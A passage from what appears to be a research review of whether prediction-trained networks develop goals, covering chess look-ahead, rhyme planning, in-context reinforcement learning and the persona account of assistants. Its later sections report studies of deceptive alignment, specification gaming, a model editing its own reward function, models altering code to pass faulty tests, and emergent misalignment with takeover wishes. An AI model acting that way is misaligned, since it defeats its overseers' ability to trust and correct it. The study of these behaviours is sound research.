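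An attention layer is well suited to this calculation. It compares the current item with each earlier one and adds up what followed the earlier items, weighted by the comparisons, which is the kind of sum the first gradient step needs. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that one layer of simplified attention can perform a gradient step exactly, and that several layers can carry out a faster procedure for the same problem.

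They then checked whether training produces these algorithms. A trained one-layer network matched a single step of gradient descent almost exactly, both in its weights and in its errors. In deeper simplified networks, a formula with 16 parameters could replace the 3,200 trained parameters in each attention head with almost no loss of accuracy. In standard transformers with three and seven layers, errors fell with sequence length almost exactly as they did for three and seven steps of the faster procedure, which the researchers had tuned to predict well, not to resemble the networks.

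The evidence is strongest for the one-layer network, whose weights could be compared directly with the theory. The match in the standard transformers is less decisive, because different procedures that approach the same best fit can produce similar errors. However, the next item also became easier to read from the internal state with each layer, as the theory predicts.

These networks are mesa-optimisers in a fairly literal sense, but they optimise only how well a temporary model fits the sequence so far. They don't choose actions, unlike a network that ran a reinforcement learning algorithm on its input. The experiment therefore shows that prediction training can produce an optimiser, and that an optimiser inside a predictor needn't have goals about the world.

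### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess adds actions and opponents. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. The engine plays games against itself. At each position, the search program explores possible continuations, and the network learns to predict how often the program tried each move. The network therefore learns its move predictions from a demonstrator that searches and plays to win. The network also guides the search, so each improvement in the network improves the demonstrator, much as the model in the card game improved when it was retrained on its own games.

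Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, switched off the search program and studied the network alone. It has 15 layers and chooses a move in a single pass. In one of their puzzles, White has to sacrifice a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White mates with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6.

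They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version didn't, since these were likely to need look-ahead. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered the best move. They ran the network on both boards and copied the network's internal state for one square at a time from the changed board to the original. This is *activation patching*, which tests whether the network uses the information stored in a particular place.

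Patching the square where White's second move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a 50% probability to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, the most important one in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. A single attention head often carried information from the second move's square back to the first move's square. Blocking that one connection lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier also predicted White's second move from the network's internal state with 92% accuracy.

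This is good evidence that the network uses information about a future move to choose the present one, at least in puzzles like these. A search must also compare alternatives, which Jenner and colleagues did not test. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also reports evidence that the network considers several lines of play, though how much the network looks ahead varies a lot with the position.

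The chess network Leela doesn't always play a winning line it has found. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had found the solution but the final output was a different move. Look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles, but 87.3% of them involved a sacrifice, and later layers favoured safer play. Steering the network away from safer play recovered the solution in 71.7% of the puzzles.

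The network also estimates who will win from a position. In 97.0% of these puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose, so it doesn't always choose the move it rates highest. It also doesn't perfectly predict the search program it learned from, which would have put almost all of its weight on the correct move. Look-ahead seems to be one of several influences on the output, and a tendency towards safe moves can outweigh it.

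These results are consistent with a network that looks ahead to predict a search program's moves. It reaches some of the program's conclusions, but it processes the whole board in one pass instead of visiting positions one after another. The results can't rule out that winning has become the network's own goal, because every game in its training data shows a player trying to win. A better test would use a network trained on players with different aims, including some who try to lose. If the same look-ahead mechanism found losing moves when the input indicated a player trying to lose, the objective would belong to the simulated player.

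*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent that learned from reward, without demonstrators, to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent's internal state contained plans that predicted the long-term effects of its actions, and editing those plans changed what it did. It played better when it had extra time to compute, and its method resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at once. This agent is the closest of these examples to a network that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own, but its training rewarded it for reaching that goal.

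### Planned rhymes

Language models provide evidence from varied data. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. The model was trained first to predict text and then to act as an assistant. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers found internal features (patterns of activity that stand for concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model looks for a rhyme before it starts the line, not when it nears the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changes the middle of the line as well as its end. When they inserted a feature for an unrelated planned word into 25 poems, the model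 ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

The editing experiments come close to meeting the strongest definition of having a goal, with the last word of a line as the destination. But a different first line in the prompt produces a different destination, so the experiments support the idea that the model simulates a writer working towards a rhyme. They also provide little evidence of search, since a model can have two candidate words active at once without scoring them against an objective.

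In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested how common this kind of planning is across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base models. They subtracted a model's average internal state for first lines with one rhyme from its average for first lines with another, then added the difference to its internal state at a single token near the end of a new first line. This reliably changed the rhyme in the model's second line. One model's ending changed from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light", so the words leading up to the rhyme changed too.

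Maar and colleagues also removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked each model to supply the missing word. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than expected by chance, so the words they had already written must have been leading towards that rhyme. The researchers call implicit planning universal in language models.

However, the most effective place to intervene was often the last word of the first line. Changing the model's representation of that word is much like changing the word itself, so the rhyme would change even if the model planned nothing until later. To test whether the model had planned the rhyme by the end of the line, Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, patched only the line break. The rhyme could be read from the line break in the larger models of all three families they tested, but only Gemma-3-27B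 used it. In that model, patching the line break produced the other prompt's rhyme up to 63% of the time, though this figure comes from just five pairs of prompts. The same intervention had almost no effect in every other model, including a 70-billion-parameter one, because those models still relied on the last word of the first line.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a network plans only if it has an internal representation that causes a later word and also shapes the words before it. Being able to read the later word from the network isn't enough, because a program that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 also has a predictable future but has no plan. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" only if "accountant" is to follow.

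Only the largest model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and amplifying them helped models that had chosen the wrong article. In couplets, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead. These studies provide evidence that many language models plan a short way ahead and a few plan further, although there is considerable disagreement about what counts as a plan.

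Some of this planning comes from prediction training alone. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that a base model already plans in poems, though less effectively than its instruction-tuned version. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) reports that how far ahead models plan depends on the task, and that they keep information about correct continuations they don't use. Keeping this information helps a predictor assign a probability to every likely continuation, whereas an agent pursuing one outcome could drop the alternatives once it had chosen.

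### Would the search acquire a goal of its own?

The last step of the argument, from performing search to having a persistent goal, has the least evidence. None of the chess or rhyme experiments tested whether a goal stays the same when the input calls for a different one.

The main argument against this step, which Janus also used against the role-player view, is that next-token training is short-sighted and doesn't reward a network for distorting its predictions to bring about a later result. But such training can still reward a plan that spans a whole line, as the rhymes suggest, and it can leave a long-term goal in place if that goal never makes predictions worse. Hubinger and colleagues call one such case *deceptive alignment*, where an agent predicts accurately only so that training won't change its goal.

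In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues consider nine things that training a large language model might produce. They reject a loose collection of heuristics, arguing that predicting people should take some optimisation. They also reject a simulator that only picks which person to simulate, because what people write depends on the world around them. The remaining candidates are networks that predict directly, agents whose goal is accuracy, and deceptive agents with some other goal.

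One way to compare these candidates is to ask how much information training would have to add to a network that already has a good model of the world. Making the network satisfy human preferences would take a lot of information, because those preferences are complicated. A deceptive agent could have a much simpler goal and work out during training what people want to see. If training favours simplicity, that is a reason to expect deception. But accurate prediction is about as simple as a goal can be, so a deceptive agent would have little or no advantage in simplicity over a predictor.

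A language model predicts text that someone collected from certain websites over certain years, rather than observing the world directly. Hubinger and colleagues compare this collection process to a camera. An honest predictor has to represent the process and extend it to new cases, such as text from years after its data end. A deceptive agent could skip this and work out as it went along which predictions serve its goal, but it would need some way of telling whether it was achieving that goal, which also takes information. Hubinger and colleagues think the outcome depends largely on whether the predictor or the agent is simpler, and suggest keeping data collection simple to help the honest predictor.

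They also give weight to the short-sightedness of the training, and to how slightly understanding its own situation helps a network predict text. A network without that understanding can't be deceptive in this sense. However, predicting people requires machinery for long-term planning, which later training could repurpose. They worry especially about reinforcement learning, which might keep the planning machinery of a simulated helpful agent and discard the rest of the simulation.

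They conclude that prediction is the easiest goal they know of to instil in a network, and that it is plausible, though not certain, that training a network to predict will produce a predictor. Even if it does, they see a danger in how the predictor manages its own computation, because it might search for programs that help it predict and end up running a harmful one. A pure predictor would have no reason to avoid that, unlike an agent with good aims.

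The argument from simplicity is reasonable, but nobody has measured the quantities it compares. The chess results are also a reason not to rule out heuristics yet. Leela predicts a search program well enough to play strong chess, but it combines look-ahead with heuristics, which sometimes override the look-ahead. A language model could be a similar mixture, with no single goal to identify.

There is better evidence that engineers can repurpose a predictor's internal representations. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that sequence models form internal representations of extended stretches of behaviour. Applying reinforcement learning directly to these representations let the models learn from rare rewards in cases where ordinary reinforcement learning, which explores one token at a time, failed. Because the goal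 in that experiment came from the reward, the result supports the worry about later training more than the claim that prediction alone would produce an agent.

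## In-context reinforcement learning: learning, or imitating a learner

*In-context reinforcement learning* happens when a network gets better at a new task as its input fills with attempts and rewards, while its weights stay the same. For example, a network can't adapt to a change in the rules of a card game if its input contains only the cards, but it might if the input also contains earlier games and their results. Some networks acquire this ability by being trained to predict records of other learners, which raises the question of whether they are learning or only imitating a learner.

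### Predicting a learner's next move

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, recorded reinforcement learning programs while they were still learning. Each record, called a learning history, goes from a program's first clumsy attempts at a task to its last skilful ones. A transformer then learns to predict the program's actions by minimising

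$$-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log p\big(a^{(n)}_t \mid h^{(n)}_{t-1},\,o^{(n)}_t\big)$$

where $n$ numbers the tasks, $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, and $h_{t-1}$ is what the program saw, did and earned before that, including in earlier runs. This is behaviour cloning, but unlike in Gato, the demonstrator improves within the stretch of data that the network reads.

One of the tasks was Dark Room, a 9 × 9 grid with an invisible goal. The player knows its position, starts each run in the middle, and earns a point if it reaches the goal within 20 steps. A network predicting a move from late in a history has to infer the goal's location from earlier rewards. A network predicting a move from the middle of a history also has to estimate how much the program has learned so far.

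After training on 2,000 histories, the network started new tasks with an empty input, explored until it found the goal, and then returned to it in later runs. It also learned a harder task in which the player must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. That task has 6,561 versions, fewer than 2,000 of which appeared in training.

Two comparisons show that the ability to learn in context depends on the training data and the length of the input. A network trained only on expert runs failed to learn in most of the tasks, because its data contained no examples of improvement. Networks whose input covered less than about one run didn't learn either, and near-optimal learning required an input covering two to four runs.

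Laskin and colleagues also filled the networks' input with play from a half-trained program. The network trained on experts continued at roughly that level, while the network trained on learning histories improved until it was nearly optimal. This complicates Hubinger's test, under which a predictor should continue bad play and an agent should not. Here a pure predictor recovers from bad play, because bad play usually came before better play in its training data. The test therefore works only if we know what followed bad play in the training data.

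The network needed less experience than the programs it had learned from because of how Laskin and colleagues made the records. In Dark Room, the source was 100 copies of a program that played in parallel and pooled what they learned. Each copy had its own history, which therefore shows a player improving faster than its own experience would allow. For a source with a single copy, the researchers kept only every tenth run, so the player in the records seemed to improve about ten times as fast. A network that faithfully imitates either set of records will learn fast. The source programs ended up slightly better than the network.

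### Predicting the best move

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network called the *Decision-Pretrained Transformer* to predict an expert's action using only the evidence a learner would have. Each training example contains a sample of experience from one task, a state, and the best action in that state. The experience can come from random play, but an expert who already knows the task supplies the best action.

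The first experiments used *bandits*, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines, called arms, with unknown average payouts. The network was not explicitly trained to explore, but when it chose its own pulls on new five-armed bandits, it lost no more reward over 500 pulls than two standard algorithms designed to balance exploring against using what they know.

In another experiment, the arms' payouts depended on a hidden formula that was the same in every task. The experience in the training examples came from Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that in this version ignored the formula. The network learned new bandits much faster than Thompson sampling did, and almost as fast as an algorithm that was given the relevant part of the formula at the start. But the network's training labels always named the best arm, so it was imitating an expert that had information Thompson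 sampling lacked.

The method also works for tasks with several steps. Lee and colleagues trained the network on 80 goals in a larger Dark Room and tested it on 20 others. Given a sample of random play that averaged 1.1 points per run, the network earned 61.5. In a version with three tasks, it was given expert demonstrations of two and found a path that solved the third, which is a form of stitching. It did about as well when the labels came from trained programs rather than perfect players.

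### Guessing the task and acting accordingly

Both methods have a Bayesian interpretation. The network infers which task it probably faces and acts as the demonstrators in its data would act in that task. If $D$ is the experience so far, $\tau$ a possible task, and $\pi_\tau$ the demonstrator's policy in it, then

$$\pi(a\mid D)=\sum_\tau p(\tau\mid D)\,\pi_\tau(a)$$

For the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, $\pi_\tau$ always plays the best action for task $\tau$, while for the network trained on learning histories, $\pi_\tau$ is the policy of a learner at some stage of its training. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats the Decision-Pretrained Transformer as one case of a general method in which a network imitates an expert algorithm.

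Lee and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained version of their network performs *posterior sampling*, which in bandits is called Thompson sampling. A posterior sampler draws a possible task at random, with probabilities that reflect the evidence so far, and takes the best action for that task.

Take a bandit with two arms, A and B, that either win or lose. Before any pulls, every win probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely for each arm. Then A wins once and loses once, and B wins once. By Bayes' rule, the density for A's win probability $a$ is now $6a(1-a)$, and the density for B's win probability $b$ is $2b$. For a given $a$, the chance that B is better is $1-a^2$. Averaging over $a$ gives

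$$P(b>a)=\int_0^1 6a(1-a)(1-a^2)\,da=1-0.3=0.7$$

so a posterior sampler picks B with probability 0.7. The order of the pulls makes no difference, because only the number of wins and losses on each arm enters the calculation.

A predictor should also output 0.7, because B is the better arm, and therefore the expert's label, in 70% of the training bandits with this record. The network tries A three times in ten because the record doesn't show which bandit it faces, not because trying A would provide information.

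With only one pull left, exploring is pointless, so a player who wanted to win would pull B and win with probability 2/3. The sampler would still pull A 30% of the time, which lowers its probability of winning to 0.62. How much the Decision-Pretrained Transformer explores also depends on the code that chooses actions from its predictions. Lee and colleagues sampled from those predictions when the model had to learn from its own pulls, and took the most likely action when it had a fixed set of records.

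The theorem requires that the actions in the sample of experience depend only on what the player had observed, not on hidden knowledge of the task. This condition also explains why auto-suggestive delusion does no harm here, since a pull of B is no evidence that B is good, whether it appears in the records or the network made it. Ortega and colleagues' counterfactual teaching has the same structure, with labels from an expert and a history of uninformed actions. When Lee and colleagues broke the condition by mixing expert play into the experience, the resulting network behaved more like an algorithm that avoids arms it has little evidence about.

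For tasks with several steps, the theorem covers a network that reads its own earlier moves in the current run as if the expert had made them. If it has gone left, it continues as though the goal were known to be on the left. This auto-suggestive delusion is useful here because it commits the network to one guess for a whole run, as posterior sampling does. The network that Lee and colleagues tested does not read its earlier moves this way and only approximates posterior sampling in such tasks.

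### Do trained networks behave this way?

The theorem assumes perfect training. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trained networks have two properties that any posterior sampler must have.

The first is that the order of the evidence doesn't matter. In the example, the sampler must give B a probability of 0.7 whether A's loss came first or last. Chen and Du's team sorted the pulls in each record from lowest to highest reward. For bandits with continuous payouts, they also replaced each arm's rewards with new ones that had the same total, which should make no difference either.

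The second is the *martingale property*. If the network simulates future pulls using its own predictions, its probability of choosing an arm may rise or fall, but on average it must stay the same. The two-armed bandit has four possible next results.

| Next result | Chance | New probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| B wins | 0.7 × 2/3 | 0.8 |
| B loses | 0.7 × 1/3 | 0.5 |
| A wins | 0.3 × 1/2 | 0.6 |
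| A loses | 0.3 × 1/2 | 0.8 |

The new probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, average exactly 0.7. If they averaged 0.75, the sampler should already have given B a higher probability.

The experiments used three small four-layer transformers. The first, an ordinary Decision-Pretrained Transformer, doesn't predict rewards, so it can't simulate future pulls. The second, DPT′, predicts the best arm and the reward it gives. The third, GDPT, predicts the next pull and its reward in records of Thompson sampling, so it is similar to the network trained on learning histories.

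Every network failed every test of rearranged evidence, on all three kinds of bandit and at every record length. DPT′ also failed every martingale test. GDPT failed all but two, where the evidence against it fell just short of the usual threshold (p-values of 0.099 and 0.094). But on bandits with normally distributed rewards, GDPT's total losses were close to Thompson sampling's. Matching an algorithm's score is therefore weak evidence that a network performs the same computation.

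Sensitivity to order isn't the main cause. When the researchers redesigned two of the networks so that order could have no effect, both still reacted to the replaced rewards, and DPT′ still failed the martingale tests.

Each test used 5,000 samples, so these p-values, many of them below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, show that the deviations are real but not that they are large. Sorting also creates records with all the losses before all the wins, which would have been rare in training. And DPT′ would probably fail the martingale test even with perfect training. It learned the rewards of the best arm, so when it simulates pulling B, it generates a reward as if B were the best arm, much as the trader in the earlier example expected a profit from its own purchases. In the two-armed bandit, this error would raise the average from 0.70 to 0.71. GDPT's failures are better evidence, because it learned from pulls whose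 rewards were not selected this way.

A perfect predictor of GDPT's training data would be a posterior sampler, so the failures show that GDPT simulates Thompson sampling imperfectly. This is compatible with the simulation hypothesis, which doesn't require perfect simulation. The failures don't support the own-goal hypothesis either. Rearranging the evidence would not affect a player who uses Bayes' rule correctly and always pulls the arm with the higher expected payout, but that player would fail the martingale test. The player is certain to choose B now, but the expected probability of choosing B after one more pull is only five in six (if the player breaks ties at random). The networks failed both kinds of test, which looks more like approximate prediction than exact pursuit of reward.

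### What transformers can compute and what training finds

Another approach is to ask which learning algorithms a transformer could run internally. Most of the theory concerns *temporal-difference learning*, which estimates the value of each state from the states that follow it. After a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, the error is

$$\delta=r+\gamma\,v(s')-v(s)$$

where $v$ is the current estimate and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose that on the nine-square board a learner values b1 at 5 and b2 at 8, and counts later rewards in full. Moving up from b1 costs a point, so the error is −1 + 8 − 5 = 2, and the learner should raise its estimate for b1.

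Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, study a simplified transformer in which each layer can make one round of these corrections to values for the task in the input. They prove that its error approaches zero as the number of layers grows. They also prove that no weights achieve a lower training loss than the ones that make these corrections. The proofs assume that the network is given the exact probabilities of moving between states, which a learner wouldn't normally know.

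Two papers remove some of the simplifications. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to the standard form of attention, but the error is guaranteed to shrink with depth only if the way the network weights similar states meets a certain condition. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single layer can do the same work by writing out intermediate steps, each of which makes one more round of corrections. The error shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor set by how much experience the input contains.

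All three papers are about estimating how good a fixed policy is, but a learner must also improve its policy. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) construct transformer weights that perform one update of SARSA, which estimates the value of each action, or of actor-critic, which adjusts a policy along with its value estimates. The transformer outputs the updated numbers, and an external program uses them to choose actions, collects a new run, and feeds that run back to the transformer. Learning therefore requires both the transformer and the program.

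Such results are easy to overread because they establish different things. A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Wang, Chandra and Zhang call the constructions in *Transformers as Decision Makers* overly complicated and see no evidence that they can be learned. A proof that the weights are a global minimum is stronger, but other weights might reach the same minimum, and training might stop before reaching any of them.

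Liang and Lai go furthest in analyzing training, proving that gradient descent, in the limit of tiny steps, reaches the right weights if it starts close enough to them and the training tasks are varied enough. In their experiments, trained networks developed the predicted structure and guided policies to nearly the best possible returns on new tasks. However, Liang and Lai trained the networks to match updates that a SARSA or actor-critic program had already computed, so the results show that transformers can learn to imitate a learning rule.

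Networks trained without a learner to imitate are more informative about whether learning can arise by itself. In what Wang, Chandra and Zhang call reinforcement pretraining, a network is trained only to choose good actions or estimate values accurately across many tasks. They think it unsurprising that a network trained to copy a learning algorithm behaves like one, and more surprising that these networks do too. Their experiments, and those of both groups led by Xie, found that the temporal-difference weights emerged from such training in small, controlled settings. These networks run a learning process that no demonstrator showed them, but they learn a value estimate, so they are still closer to the optimisers that serve prediction than to an agent choosing what to do.

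### Language models and rewards in the prompt

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues looked for similar computations in Meta's language model Llama 3 70B. In their first task, the model chose left or right twice and then received a reward that depended on where it ended up. The prompt included an instruction to maximise reward. Each of the 100 games had 30 rounds, the first seven of which were random.

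The large model did much better than chance and often found the best route, while a version with 8 billion parameters learned nothing. A standard temporal-difference learning algorithm described the large model's choices better than a version that used only immediate reward. The hypothesis that the model simply repeated earlier choices described them worse than chance.

The researchers then used a second network to break the model's internal state into simpler features. One feature partway through the model correlated with temporal-difference errors at 0.58. Its activation jumped when the researchers changed the rewards, or the effects of the moves, halfway through a game. Switching the feature off made the model play worse and less like the learning algorithm, so the feature contributes to the model's choices.

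In a second task, the model predicted the moves of another program that was learning to cross a grid. Its predictions were better when the prompt gave the program's true rewards rather than random ones, and switching off four temporal-difference features made them worse. In a third task, which had no rewards, the model read a random walk through a network of places, and similar signals appeared as it learned which places led to which.

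Temporal-difference signals in a language model can help it earn reward when the prompt asks for it, predict another learner, or learn a map. All three uses are consistent with a simulator that has good general-purpose machinery for processing sequences, so these signals are not evidence that the model has reward as a goal.

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) showed that rewards in a prompt can also improve a language model's answers to harder problems. After each attempt, the researchers added the answer and a number labelled "Reward" to the prompt and asked again, with instructions either to try something different or to build on the best attempts so far. One test was the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. After 50 attempts, GPT-4.1 had solved 90% of the puzzles. Sampling 50 independent answers solved 49%, even though a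 checker that knew the right answer picked the best of the 50. The rewards came from GPT-4.1 itself, which rated how likely each step was to lead to 24.

Replacing every reward with zero made the results worse, and so did showing only the last three attempts. Asking for different answers without giving rewards was much less effective, so the gain didn't come from variety alone. In another test, the model tried to reproduce the abstracts of papers written after its training data ended, so information about their wording could only have come through the rewards. Its score for how much of the real wording it had recovered kept rising over 200 attempts, while other methods soon levelled off.

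Song and colleagues call this a "duck test", meaning that a process with all the outward signs of reinforcement learning probably is reinforcement learning. The experiments show that the model uses rewards to improve. But a simulator would pass the same test if it were continuing the record of a person who learns from scores, and the prompt describes such a person fairly explicitly. They also found that 29% of the attention heads they examined in another model changed how much weight they put on an answer depending on its reward, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but a simulator of a learner would need such heads too.

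### What a simulated learner pursues

A network that simulates a learner is itself learning, just as a simulated calculation gives a real answer. When a network finds the goal in Dark Room and returns to it, it has used information from the task to act better in it, whether or not it is imitating another learner. It also meets Kenton and colleagues' criterion for an agent, at least for the kinds of change it can handle, because it acts differently when the effects of its actions change. This doesn't show that the network has a goal of its own, so we need to know what it pursues when the reward in its input changes.

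Laskin and colleagues tested this with a ten-armed bandit. The reward was behind an odd-numbered arm 95% of the time in training and behind an even-numbered arm 95% of the time in the test. Their network did almost as well on the test bandits as the algorithm it had learned from, so it was using the rewards in its input to choose arms rather than defaulting to odd ones.

A network trained directly to earn reward over several runs did well on the training bandits but failed on the reversed ones, probably because favoring odd arms had always earned it more reward in training. The algorithm that Laskin and colleagues' network imitated makes no such assumption and tries every arm, and the network learned to do the same. So in this test the imitator adapted to the new rewards better than the network trained for reward.

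How quickly an imitator reaches the reward is evidence about whether it wants the reward. Suppose the input contains a visit to the goal amid a lot of random play. A player who wanted reward would go straight there, as Lee and colleagues' network did. A network trained on learning histories did worse with the same random data. Lee and colleagues explain that it was trained to play better than the input, but not necessarily as well as possible. A faithful simulator of a gradual learner should behave this way, so the result counts against the idea that reward is the network's own goal.

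A more direct test would include demonstrators with opposite goals. Suppose half the histories come from Thompson samplers that seek wins and half from ones that seek losses. After a single win on arm A, the first kind pulls A again with probability 2/3 and the second kind with probability 1/3. If a network trained on both pulled A a second time, that pull would make it more likely to continue as a win-seeker. We should expect the same weights to produce win-seeking in some games and loss-seeking in others. None of the experiments here used such data. Their demonstrators all sought reward or already knew the best action, so following reward and imitating the demonstrators led to much the same behaviour.

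In language models, the reward in the input can also differ from what the user wants. McKee-Reid, Sträter and Martinez (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, had OpenAI models with fixed weights attempt tasks repeatedly and reflect on their results. GPT-4o, o1-preview and smaller versions of both sometimes turned to *specification gaming*, getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Earlier work had produced such behaviour by training models on a series of easily gamed tasks, but here reflection in the prompt was enough. When the researchers retrained GPT-4o-mini on high-scoring outputs found this way, it edited its own reward function in very rare cases.

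*COBALT* (2026) reports a related problem in newer models. The models wrote programs and received feedback from tests, some of which were incorrect. They couldn't alter the tests, and they often changed their code to satisfy the incorrect ones. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

Both results suggest that a model learning in context will follow the feedback it receives even when that feedback doesn't match the task. The idea that a simulator's goals come from its input is therefore less reassuring, since a faulty test is also part of the input. The results don't show that the models value the score itself. A programmer who trusts the tests would also change the code to pass them, and the text that language models learn from includes many examples of people gaming a target. All of these models were also trained further after learning to predict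 text, which may have made them seek reward for other reasons.

An experimenter could learn more by telling the model partway through that the scoring has been reversed, so that high numbers now mean failure. A model that treats scores as evidence about what the user wants should switch to seeking low ones. If it showed that it understood the change but kept pursuing high scores across many different prompts, high scores themselves would seem to be its goal.

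## Language models: simulated characters and the effect of reinforcement learning

Models trained on robotics or board games are easier to study than language models because an experimenter can set the target return and usually knows what the demonstrators wanted. The results only partly apply to language models, which take no target return as input, learn from millions of demonstrators, and usually go through further training on their own answers.

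A language model has no return slot, so a user has to describe the desired quality in words. For example, the prompt naming a careful "Professor Smith" made a model's answers more truthful. But "Professor" is a much less precise label than a return computed from a finished run, and even an exact return had little effect on some Decision Transformers. We therefore can't assume that a description in a prompt controls a language model tightly.

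Language models learn from many demonstrators, which favours the simulation hypothesis. On the HalfCheetah running task, the Decision Transformer followed requests far better when its data covered many levels of skill. Text covers many more levels, and its writers include people with opposite aims, so no single goal would explain all of a base model's output.

The control experiments are most relevant to further training. In reinforcement learning on a chatbot, the model writes several answers to a question, a *grader* (a program or another model) scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This resembles retraining on successful games, which under ideal conditions converges to the policy most likely to succeed. After similar practice, the hopping robot performed equally well for almost any requested return. If chatbots change in the same way, their behaviour should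 come to depend less on the prompt and more on what the grader rewarded.

How much they change depends partly on whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or only makes existing ones more common. Suppose a base model solves an equation by a reliable method in 5% of its attempts and guesses in the rest. Training it to use the reliable method every time would greatly raise its score without teaching it anything new. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning selects among strategies from the pretraining data in this way, favoring different strategies for different problems. It reports that improvement in the strategies themselves is sometimes a secondary cause of the gains. The question remains open, and *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) cites work in which prolonged training expanded the range of problems a model could reason through.

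### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, applies the idea of selection to an assistant's personality. A developer can turn a base model into a simple chatbot by giving it a transcript of a conversation between a user and an "Assistant" and having it write the Assistant's next line. Later training adjusts the weights to improve those lines. Marks and colleagues argue that the trained model is still writing lines for a character, and that training mostly refines its representation of that character.

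Shanahan and colleagues' role-play account describes how a conversation narrows down the possible characters. In the persona selection model, training narrows them down, so the result lasts from one conversation to the next. Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give the example's answer to its question. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character in other ways too.

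Bayes' rule gives an idealised version of this. Suppose a model assigns a 97% probability to the Assistant being careful, 2% to careless and 1% to malicious. When a user asks for ordinary code, the careful character includes a security hole 1% of the time, the careless one 30% and the malicious one 50%. One flawed answer cuts the probability of the careful character to 47%. A second cuts it to 2% and raises the probability of the malicious character to 57%. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would have supplied it, so the same answers would barely change the probabilities.

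Real training proceeds in many small steps and needn't follow Bayes' rule. Marks and colleagues think the strict version of this view, that later training only updates on evidence like this, is somewhat too strong.

### How training on bad code changes other answers

The best-known evidence for the character account is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. These answers included wishes to harm people or take over the world.

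Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way. Neither did models trained on the insecure code when the user requests in the training data gave a legitimate reason for it, such as a computer security class. Another model was trained to give insecure answers only when the prompt contained a certain trigger, and it was broadly misaligned only when the trigger was present.

The security-class result suggests that the extra training didn't simply damage the model's earlier safety training, since the model learned to produce the same code and stayed well behaved. The character account predicts that result, because a helpful teacher would also write insecure code for a class. Developers now use this effect in *inoculation prompting*, which changes the training prompts to ask for the unwanted behaviour so that the behaviour is weaker evidence about the Assistant's character.

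A more serious rival explanation is that a network may learn a general shift towards harmful output more easily than a rule that applies only to code, and it could do so without representing any particular kind of person. Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o that found an internal "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening the feature made misaligned answers more common, and suppressing it made them rarer. In ordinary text, the feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. This connects the shift to characters, although a feature that tracks harmful speech would also be active on such quotations.

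Another of their examples is harder to explain as a shift towards harm. A model trained to use archaic names for birds then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the nineteenth century. Old bird names are harmless, but a person who used them would probably have lived at that time.

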